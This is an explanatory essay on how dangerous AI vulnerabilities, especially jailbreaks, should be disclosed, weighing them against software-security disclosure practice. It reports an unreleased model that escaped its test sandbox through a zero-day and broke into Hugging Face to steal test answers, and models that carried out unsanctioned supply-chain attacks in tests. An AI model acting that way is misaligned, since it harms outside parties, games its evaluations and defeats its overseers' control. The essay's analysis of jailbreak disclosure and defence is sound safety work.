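# Transparency duties and security secrecy in reporting dangerous AI vulnerabilities

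## What is a dangerous AI vulnerability, and who has a claim to know about it?

A dangerous AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone could exploit to cause serious harm. These systems are mostly general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers try to stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and other crimes. Other people regularly find ways around those protections, or discover that a model can do something more dangerous than anyone expected.

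The finder is the person or organisation that makes such a discovery, and may be an academic, a hobbyist, a rival company, a government laboratory or the developer's own staff. A finder must decide whom to tell, how much and how soon. After long argument, people in software security settled on a default called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the problem and publishes later on an agreed timetable. Whether that default suits AI depends partly on what the finder has found, and the terms for different kinds of findings are easy to confuse.

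### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and capabilities

"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI systems, uses it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is unwritten. A system can have a flaw even when nobody is trying to misuse it, as when a chatbot gives an honest user the wrong dose of a medicine.

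A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. Suppose an email assistant follows instructions that strangers hide in incoming messages, even instructions to forward private mail. That flaw is a vulnerability from the day the assistant goes on sale. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred, such as when a stranger sends one of these messages and the assistant forwards the mail.

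Safety engineers say "hazard" where security specialists say "vulnerability", and Longpre and colleagues give both words the same definition. Their reporting form avoids this difference in terminology by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

A case from July 2026 has most of these elements. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that it escaped through a "zero-day" vulnerability, meaning one unknown to the software's maker, in Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. The flaw in Artifactory was already a vulnerability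 before any model found it, while the break-in was an incident.

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can materially help with serious harm, and it can exist without any incident. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal risk rules. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security holes in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it found such holes in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had this evidence before release, from tests that had no victim. Such a capability is not necessarily a flaw, since a model that finds security holes for an authorised defender breaks no policy. But it makes every flaw in the protections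 around the model more dangerous.

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim gets from someone else) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In an October report, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same type of attack during one of AISI's own tests, in an incident that involved real people and organisations. Developers could take a warning from both cases, but the outsiders involved in the incident also had a reason to ask what had happened to them.

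### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers protect a deployed model in several ways at once, so that one failure need not lead to harm. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. They monitor use by reviewing past conversations for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study and counter attacks. Developers also limit access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but that only a small number of trusted partners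 received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets them to block a range of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and accepts that this will frustrate some legitimate users.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Its severity depends heavily on how much it unblocks. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one behaviour. For example, a certain wording might draw out one forbidden procedure but fail on the next. Some jailbreaks only get through requests that are blocked as a precaution and were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic placed the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 in this minor class, though others disputed how severe it was.

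A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. Newer models are harder to jailbreak, but some attempts still succeed. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, and The Decoder reported that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks.

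Sources use "universal" to mean different things. CNAS uses it for a method that may work across unrelated subjects, from hacking to biological weapons. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5, used it for a method that opens up a wide range of cyber capabilities. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was universal in the cyber sense, which does not establish that it would have worked on questions about biology.

No developer has a model that resists all jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks one is probably impossible. Better safeguards still make attacks harder. For certain types of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests run by OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards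 to catch.

### Who has a claim to know

The developer's claim is the easiest to defend, because nobody else can retrain the model or adjust its classifiers. Drawing on their experience of finding and reporting jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix them once they know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, as a useful way to inform developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But a developer needs the full method to reproduce the problem, so a thief or disloyal employee who gained access to its stored reports would find working attacks, some of them exploiting vulnerabilities not yet fixed.

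Other developers have a claim to know about a vulnerability when their models share it, which may often be the case. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many general-purpose systems, yet they found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A competitor that is warned can test its own model and fix it before attackers exploit the flaw. But each additional recipient could also leak the method, and a competitor that has already fixed its own model has less to lose from a leak than a company still working on a fix.

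Some businesses build products on a model they don't control. The code editor Cursor, for example, gives its users access to Claude. These businesses cannot repair the model, but they can switch off a feature, add their own checks, change supplier or warn their customers. A popular model may have so many business customers that sending them all a detailed notice comes close to publishing it, and a leak from any one of them would put the others' products at risk.

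People already harmed need to know what the attacker reached, whether the way in is still open, and whom they must warn. They may also want compensation. In the Hugging Face case, the company published its account on 16 July 2026. It gave the type of software involved, a package registry cache proxy (a server that keeps local copies of software packages), but didn't name the product. OpenAI publicly named it as Artifactory twelve days later, Fortune reported. By then its maker, JFrog, had heard of the vulnerability and fixed it. Telling victims how the attacker got in is risky because the same route may work against others who run the software and have not installed the fix. A leak can also harm the victims again if it exposes the private material the attacker took.

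Regulators can use a report to check a company's claims about its safeguards, compare the company with its competitors and, where the law allows, order it to fix the problem. But regulators collect reports from many companies, so a breach at one regulator could expose weaknesses across an industry. Companies that feared this would probably write vaguer reports.

Security agencies can also use the knowledge to protect likely targets. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak lets more people carry out cyberattacks, the government can help harden the systems those people would probably attack. CNAS also wants US agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try variants and test them on other companies' models. An agency that did all this would hold more dangerous information than the original report contained, so a leak from it would do more damage. An agency that also conducts espionage has its own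 reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

Outside researchers can look for variants of a flaw, build defences against it and check the developer's judgement of how severe it is. This check is useful because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, developers have an incentive to understate severity. But there are many outside researchers, few of them work under security controls, and their job is to publish. If they publish a working method, attackers can read it as soon as other researchers can.

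The public has a claim to know because it is exposed to the risk. People can use the knowledge to decide how far to rely on a product and to judge whether companies and governments are doing enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would tell users and the wider public that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so. Waiting until then matters because attackers also learn whatever is made public, and disclosure can't be undone. The same article cites reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

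### The same report as warning and instructions

A good report of a flaw includes the steps to reproduce it, which developers need to fix the flaw and attackers need to exploit it. Tools that detect software vulnerabilities for defenders may also help malicious actors find and exploit them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build working attacks from public vulnerability reports or by studying the fix, but it endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more. How far that view holds for AI depends on whether defenders can act on a disclosure before attackers do.

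Publication can also make a flaw more dangerous, even if the model has not changed. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, so posting a jailbreak may raise its overall severity.

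A jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Secrecy is most useful when the model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

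A finder does not have to choose between telling everything and telling nothing. A report on a flaw contains four layers of information, which a finder can release to different people at different times:

- existence: that there is a flaw, and in which model;
- severity: how much harm it makes possible, how broadly and how easily;
- outline: how the method works in general terms;
- exact content: the prompts that trigger the behaviour, and the outputs that the model gave.

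Readers can learn a lot from being told only that a vulnerability exists and how severe it is. According to the news about GPT-5.5, a jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every flagged cyber request. Those facts are enough for a customer or a regulator to know that the safeguards had failed badly, and they include no prompt that anyone could copy.

People who otherwise approach the problem differently support the distinction between outline and exact content. When CNAS rates how far a jailbreak has spread, it distinguishes between an openly published technique and an openly published prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but would leave researchers free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

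Prompts and outputs share a layer because both need the closest protection. A prompt loses most of its value once the developer blocks it, but instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous even after the developer repairs the model that produced them. This is a reason to redact such instructions even in a confidential report, as Barton-Cooper did when reporting a universal jailbreak to the developer xAI in October 2025. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting sexual abuse images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime even when the images are evidence, so a finder may have no lawful way to send them through an ordinary reporting form.

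The layers are also not fully separate. A skilled attacker who learns that a model's safeguards failed in six hours may decide that it is worth searching for the flaw. If a jailbreak is very simple, a one-sentence outline may be enough for a reader to reconstruct the prompt.

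## What did software security learn from its arguments over disclosure?

People who work on the security of ordinary software have long disagreed about what someone who finds a vulnerability should do with it. Some favour keeping it secret, some publishing it at once, and others coordinated disclosure. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) will fix the problem and how likely someone else is to find it in the meantime.

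### Secrecy, publication and coordination

Secrecy makes the most sense when disclosure would protect few people. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secretly held vulnerabilities, describes two ways this could happen. Software may contain so many vulnerabilities that an attacker who loses one can easily find another, so each fix gives users only modest protection. Or vulnerabilities may be so hard to find that nobody else is likely to discover the same one. Governments that keep flaws for spying or police work rely on arguments like these. The usual reply is that an attack could do so much damage that even a small chance of rediscovery (someone else independently finding the flaw) is too high.

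Supporters of publishing vulnerabilities at once, or "full disclosure", argue that attackers may already know about them. If they do, an embargo mostly hides the vulnerabilities from the victims. Publication lets users protect themselves, and it lets anyone with the right skills help write a fix. It also embarrasses a vendor that would otherwise do nothing.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a vulnerability privately and waits for a patch (a fix that users can install) before publishing. Most attackers probably don't know about the vulnerability yet, and publishing sooner would reveal it to them when users are least able to protect themselves. But a vendor who controls the publication date has little reason to hurry.

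### How coordination acquired deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body, has coordinated reports between finders and vendors since 1988, according to its *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000 it began to set vendors a time limit. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC might publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the vulnerability or when a fix required changing an established technical standard.

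Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would tell the public about vulnerabilities but continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use them in an attack. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day limit.

The best-known deadline today is twice as long. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, explains that its researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now sends the vendor a full technical description and starts a 90-day clock. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has committed to releasing one within the next 14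 days. The deadline is seven days for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This reveals that the flaw exists, the least dangerous layer of information, long before the rest. Project Zero argues that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so hearing that someone has found one in a particular product doesn't help an attacker much. Companies that build on the product benefit from the early notice because they know a patch is coming.

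Vendors also have an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014 and revised in 2018, for receiving reports from finders and publishing advisories to users. It doesn't impose a single embargo length, which is one reason 45-day and 90-day policies can coexist.

### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, gives a theoretical reason to expect disclosure deadlines to work. It models a planner, standing for a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, who decides how long a vendor has before a vulnerability is disclosed. That period affects both how fast the vendor develops a patch and how good the patch is, so the planner can use the deadline to change the vendor's behaviour and reduce the cost to society. Measuring how much difference deadlines make requires data from real vendors.

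By 29 July 2025, vendors had fixed, or still had time to fix, 2,131 of the vulnerabilities Project Zero had reported with a 90-day deadline. Another 95 had passed the deadline, and Project Zero had published them before users could get a patch. It puts the share fixed under deadline at 95.5%. It extended the deadline in only ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in computer processors (216 days). One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

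These figures are encouraging, but they come from the team that designed the policy and lack a comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for bugs that others reported, and a little-known researcher who copies the policy should probably expect slower fixes than Project Zero gets.

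A deadline is a credible threat only if the finder sometimes publishes an unfixed vulnerability, which seems likely to endanger users. Project Zero argues that in practice this neither helps nor hinders attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe only one of the several vulnerabilities an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. This argument depends on exploits being hard to build. Ablon and Bogart found that the skilled developers they studied took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The argument looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can also build working attacks.

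### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

An embargo is safest when nobody else is about to find the vulnerability, but sometimes others find it independently. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm each found it within days of each other in 2014. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often such independent discoveries happen.

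Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group of exploit developers, whom they call BUSBY. They checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public. Outsiders had found and disclosed a median of about 5.7% of the group's secret vulnerabilities by the end of each one-year interval, and 0.87% by the end of each 90-day interval. Over the whole 14 years, the figure was 40%. For the 127 exploits with good enough dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before public disclosure, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

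*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used vendors' records instead. It collected 2,679 reports of mostly high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in four pieces of software, and found that 12.7% had a second report from a different party. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure was based on only 57 vulnerabilities and poor records, which didn't show that two parties had found Heartbleed. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year came within about a month of the first report. After three months, the rate had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

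Most of the gap between the studies comes from what they counted. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found BUSBY's vulnerabilities, which professionals had chosen to build exploits for. Private developers may look in different places and rely more on manual analysis. The vendors' records cover whatever people reported, including flaws found by "fuzzing", where a program feeds software junk data until it crashes. Many people run similar fuzzing tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw when any two independent parties found it, even if one was an outsider and the other was Google's own automated fuzzing system.

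Both studies miss many discoveries by spy agencies and criminal gangs, which usually tell nobody about the flaws they find. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that the RAND figures measure how often vulnerabilities become public, while critics of government secrecy mainly worry about adversaries finding them in secret. Herr and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because they could only see rediscoveries between the first report and the patch, and few people report a flaw that already has a fix. But some of their "independent" finders may have followed the same public hints about where to look. They also had to correct their first version, which had counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports by the same person as rediscoveries. Others could check their work because most of the data was public, but nobody outside RAND can check BUSBY's data.

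The RAND figures better fit an agency deciding whether to keep a carefully chosen exploit. A finder who has just reported a bug in a popular product is much closer to the situation Herr and colleagues studied, and should expect a higher risk.

### What rediscovery means for the length of an embargo

If a flaw has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year, and rediscovery is equally likely every day, the chance that nobody rediscovers it that year is 0.943. The chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is then 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%. This is somewhat above the 0.87% that Ablon and Bogart measured directly, but still small.

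Now suppose that many people are running similar AI tools on the same code, and that the chance of someone rediscovering the flaw is 1% a day. This rate is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%.

| Length of embargo | RAND rate, 5.7% a year | Illustrative rate, 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 26% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 36% |
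| 90 days | 1.4% | 60% |

At the RAND rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, which is hardly worth rushing a patch for. At the illustrative rate, the same cut lowers the risk by 34 points.

Herr and colleagues found that much rediscovery happens early, so shortening an embargo may avoid less of it than the table suggests. A second finder may be honest and simply send the vendor another report. The calculation also leaves out leaks and theft, which make a long embargo riskier, and users who take months to install a patch.

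The biggest omission is what happens when the embargo ends. Users can start protecting themselves if the vendor has a patch on day 30, but without one, every attacker can learn from the publication about a flaw that, even at the illustrative rate, had a 74% chance of still being secret. A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly by getting the vendor to fix the flaw sooner.

### AI-assisted bug finding and the oss-security debate

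In April 2026, some of the people who receive vulnerability reports began to ask publicly whether embargoes still made sense. One of them was Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects. These projects were facing a flood of reports from people using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to the open-source security mailing list oss-security, Stanley (2026) described being tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever an LLM had found, and to stop handling such reports under embargo.

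Several others had reached similar conclusions. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that maintainers should treat such vulnerabilities as already public. Tarreau was increasingly doing so, releasing fixes immediately and leaving unneeded details out of the notes that accompany code changes (Tarreau, 2026). "Embargoes now play against security", Tarreau wrote, because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. In Tarreau's view, an attacker doesn't need the strongest model, since a determined person can run a small one several times and help it dig further.

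The most direct evidence came from Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat. Lang's team was receiving reports of the same issue from independent groups using LLMs during the embargo. Lang gave no count, so the message doesn't establish a rate, but such duplicates would be rare if the chance of rediscovery in 90 days were still around 1%. On 20 May Coopersmith (2026) added that Linux kernel maintainers and the developers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley.

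Maintainers had also created a new risk of leaks by using public LLM services to write patches and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the companies running those services train on what users type, a later model might reveal a flaw to somebody else. Colleagues who preferred to keep embargoes told Stanley that some business contracts forbid the provider to pass on what a model learns from a customer. They added that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, by which time any embargo on Stanley's projects would have ended, since those projects already cap embargoes at 90 days. They also argued that LLMs are slow and expensive, so anyone could find a flaw with one only in the sense that anyone could find it with enough time and money.

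Stanley remained doubtful about some of this but did not abandon embargoes altogether, advising colleagues to avoid them unless necessary and to be careful about using public LLM services during one. The debate weakened the case for long embargoes on flaws that common tools can find. It mattered less for flaws that take unusual skill or access to find, where the older and lower rates may still apply.

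### Anthropic's shorter timetable

Anthropic uses Claude to search other people's software for vulnerabilities, and its previous policy gave vendors 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for reports made from 1 January 2027. It aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and after 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anthropic would generally withhold full technical details until 30 days after the patch.

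Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027. If the maintainers do nothing, Anthropic would publish on 3 February. If they are making progress and ask for more time, Anthropic may wait until 17 February. If they release a patch on 20 January, users can install it at once, but the full details would normally stay private until 19 February.

Anthropic shortens the deadline to seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, with a possible seven more if the maintainer is working on it. When one pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give all the maintainers what they need before it publishes. It can adjust the deadline if the repair is exceptionally complex. It usually accepts the maintainer's judgement of how severe a flaw is, which can determine whether the period is 30 days or 45. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take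 the report to an outside coordinator, and the original deadline still applies.

The main objection is that maintainers can't work this fast. Stanley was writing about embargoes of up to 90 days, not about Anthropic's new limits, and already described processes "bursting at the seams". The strain was causing accidents that broke embargoes before a fix was ready or before the companies distributing the software had enough warning. Another participant, Lucas Holt, asked finders who publish to at least use their AI to supply a possible patch rather than leave the work to a stranger.

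Project Zero's records give some idea of how large a change a 30-day deadline would be. By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports for the year. Vendors had closed only 19 of them within 30 days and 29 within 45. Six more reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products. Vendors were working to that longer deadline, so some could presumably have gone faster. Some open-source projects already did. The maintainers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, closed each of their four reports within four days, and Linux kernel developers closed each of their five in 7 to 31 days. A capable project can evidently fix a few reports quickly, but Stanley's complaint was about the number arriving at once.

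Anthropic tries to limit that number. A human researcher generally reviews each finding before it is sent, and the company includes a candidate patch where it can. It also says it won't send a project large volumes of findings without first trying to agree on a manageable pace, except for flaws under active attack. This should reduce the load on maintainers, but the deadline only starts when Anthropic sends the report. Until then, a vulnerability has no deadline and its maintainer may not know it exists, while anyone with a similar tool can still find it.

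## Can a jailbreak be handled like a software bug?

Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a vulnerability before most attackers hear of it. The delay is worthwhile only if a fix is possible and reaches the people at risk. For a jailbreak, that depends mainly on who runs the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often block a reported jailbreak for every user at once, although the block is usually less complete than a software patch. If people have already downloaded the model, nobody can block the jailbreak on every copy.

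### What a fix consists of

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by finding and correcting the faulty lines of code, after which the old attack stops working. A jailbreak has no faulty lines to correct because the model learned its behaviour in training, so the developer has to train the model further or change the classifiers around it.

Anthropic did the second of these with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

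Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks, along with 9,999 harmless requests. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a developer can't simply block anything that resembles a reported jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that its author, a security practitioner, was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

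A test that only counted refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques.

Better engineering can reduce the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system with two stages. A probe that needs little computation monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines both the user's messages and the model's answers. This system refuses far fewer requests than Anthropic's previous one and increases computation by only about 1%.

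In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Resilient Cyber explains informally that people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules can't cover them all. The proof shows that a successful prompt always exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find one. Developers can still make that search slow and expensive.

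CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, met a similar difficulty when it applied its procedures to machine learning. In March 2020 it published a vulnerability note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Attackers who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it give wrong answers. A typical note names a product and points to a patch, but this weakness lay in the training method itself. It therefore affected a great many products, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It could only recommend training models to resist such attacks and adding other layers of defence.

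A developer may also block the examples in a report without fixing the wider problem. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, may hold back some of the attack prompts it has found so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness. Software patches are sometimes incomplete too, but an attacker can reword a request in far more ways than they can vary most software exploits.

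### Reproduction, versions and installation

Many software exploits work every time on a given version with given settings. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a jailbreak may fail twice and then succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, therefore reports the probability that a jailbreak attack succeeds within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, this probability was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026.

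Attackers can try again after a failure, which raises their chance of success above both figures. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.986^50) and about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because one person's ideas tend to resemble each other and the developer may notice the pattern and close the account. The calculation still shows why a finder should state how many times a jailbreak was tried and how often it worked, since one refusal in the developer's own test does not disprove the report.

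Two honest testers could also look at the same output and disagree about whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded, and so about whether there is anything to report. A model can stop refusing but give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls judging success an unresolved challenge and argues that existing methods often misread a model's response because they rely on poor stand-ins for harm or on an overall impression.

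A software advisory normally lists the affected versions and the first version with the fix. AI models have version names too, but the safeguards around them can change while the name stays the same. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier under the same name, so a report that a jailbreak "works on Fable 5" is ambiguous without a date. Outsiders also struggle to learn whether older attacks have been fixed, which anyone could look up for a well-documented software vulnerability. In June 2026 Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks that researchers described in 2023.

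A jailbreak fix is easier to deploy than a software patch when the developer hosts the model, because users don't have to install anything. Google Project Zero waits 30 days after a software patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. Once the developer of a hosted model changes the classifier, the change protects everyone, provided the developer has applied it to every model that shares the weakness. Attackers also can't learn from comparing the old and new code, as they often can with a software patch. But this secrecy makes the fix harder for outsiders to check, because they have to probe the model again to find out what changed.

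### Models that people have already downloaded

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model like this and run it on their own computer. The developer can't recall these copies and often doesn't know who has them. It can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but the people who run them are usually the ones an attack would hurt, so they have a reason to install the patch. Someone who uses an open-weight model to plan an attack wants the unsafe version to keep working. That person can leave out the classifiers and monitoring that surround a hosted model, and can train the model further to weaken its refusals, which may make a jailbreak unnecessary.

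Telling the developer first therefore achieves less, though it may improve the next model. Companies that host an open-weight model for their customers can also add filters, and Transluce may send them the details. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold information that would mainly help malicious actors, particularly when nobody could feasibly patch the flaw, as with open-weight models. The threat of publication pushes ordinary software vendors to produce a patch. Where no patch is possible, publishing the exact method helps attackers without pressuring anyone who could fix the problem. Publishing only that the weakness exists can still warn people deciding whether to use the model or release the weights of the next one.

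### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general way to think about such cases, by comparing how much publishing research helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication leads people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can easily reach everyone who needs it.

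Disclosing a software vulnerability often does well by these standards, since the vendor can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers at little cost. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from the software debate without checking that the same conditions held. They were writing about AI research in general, including research that people could misuse against society at large, where nobody can send out a patch.

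Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak of a hosted model, publishing an outline of it gives attackers little help and lets other researchers look for variants. Before then, publication mainly helps attackers, because only the developer can apply the fix. If several developers' models share the flaw, one developer's fix leaves the others' models exposed. For an open-weight model, a fix may never reach the copies most likely to be misused.

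### The dispute over fixability

Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave). It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. This view has some merit, because a disclosure deadline only makes sense if the vendor can meet it, and no developer can make its model immune to all jailbreaks in 90 days, or probably ever.

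Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier supports the more modest point that a developer can quickly block one reported technique. The model returned less than three weeks after the government's order of 12 June.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, reports testing how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that other developers already use in their products.

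Gleave has a stake in both the argument and the test, and a model that holds up in one test may still be breakable. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. But if Google's competitors already had defences that made attacks much harder, the difficulty of the long-term problem doesn't explain why Gemini was so easy to break.

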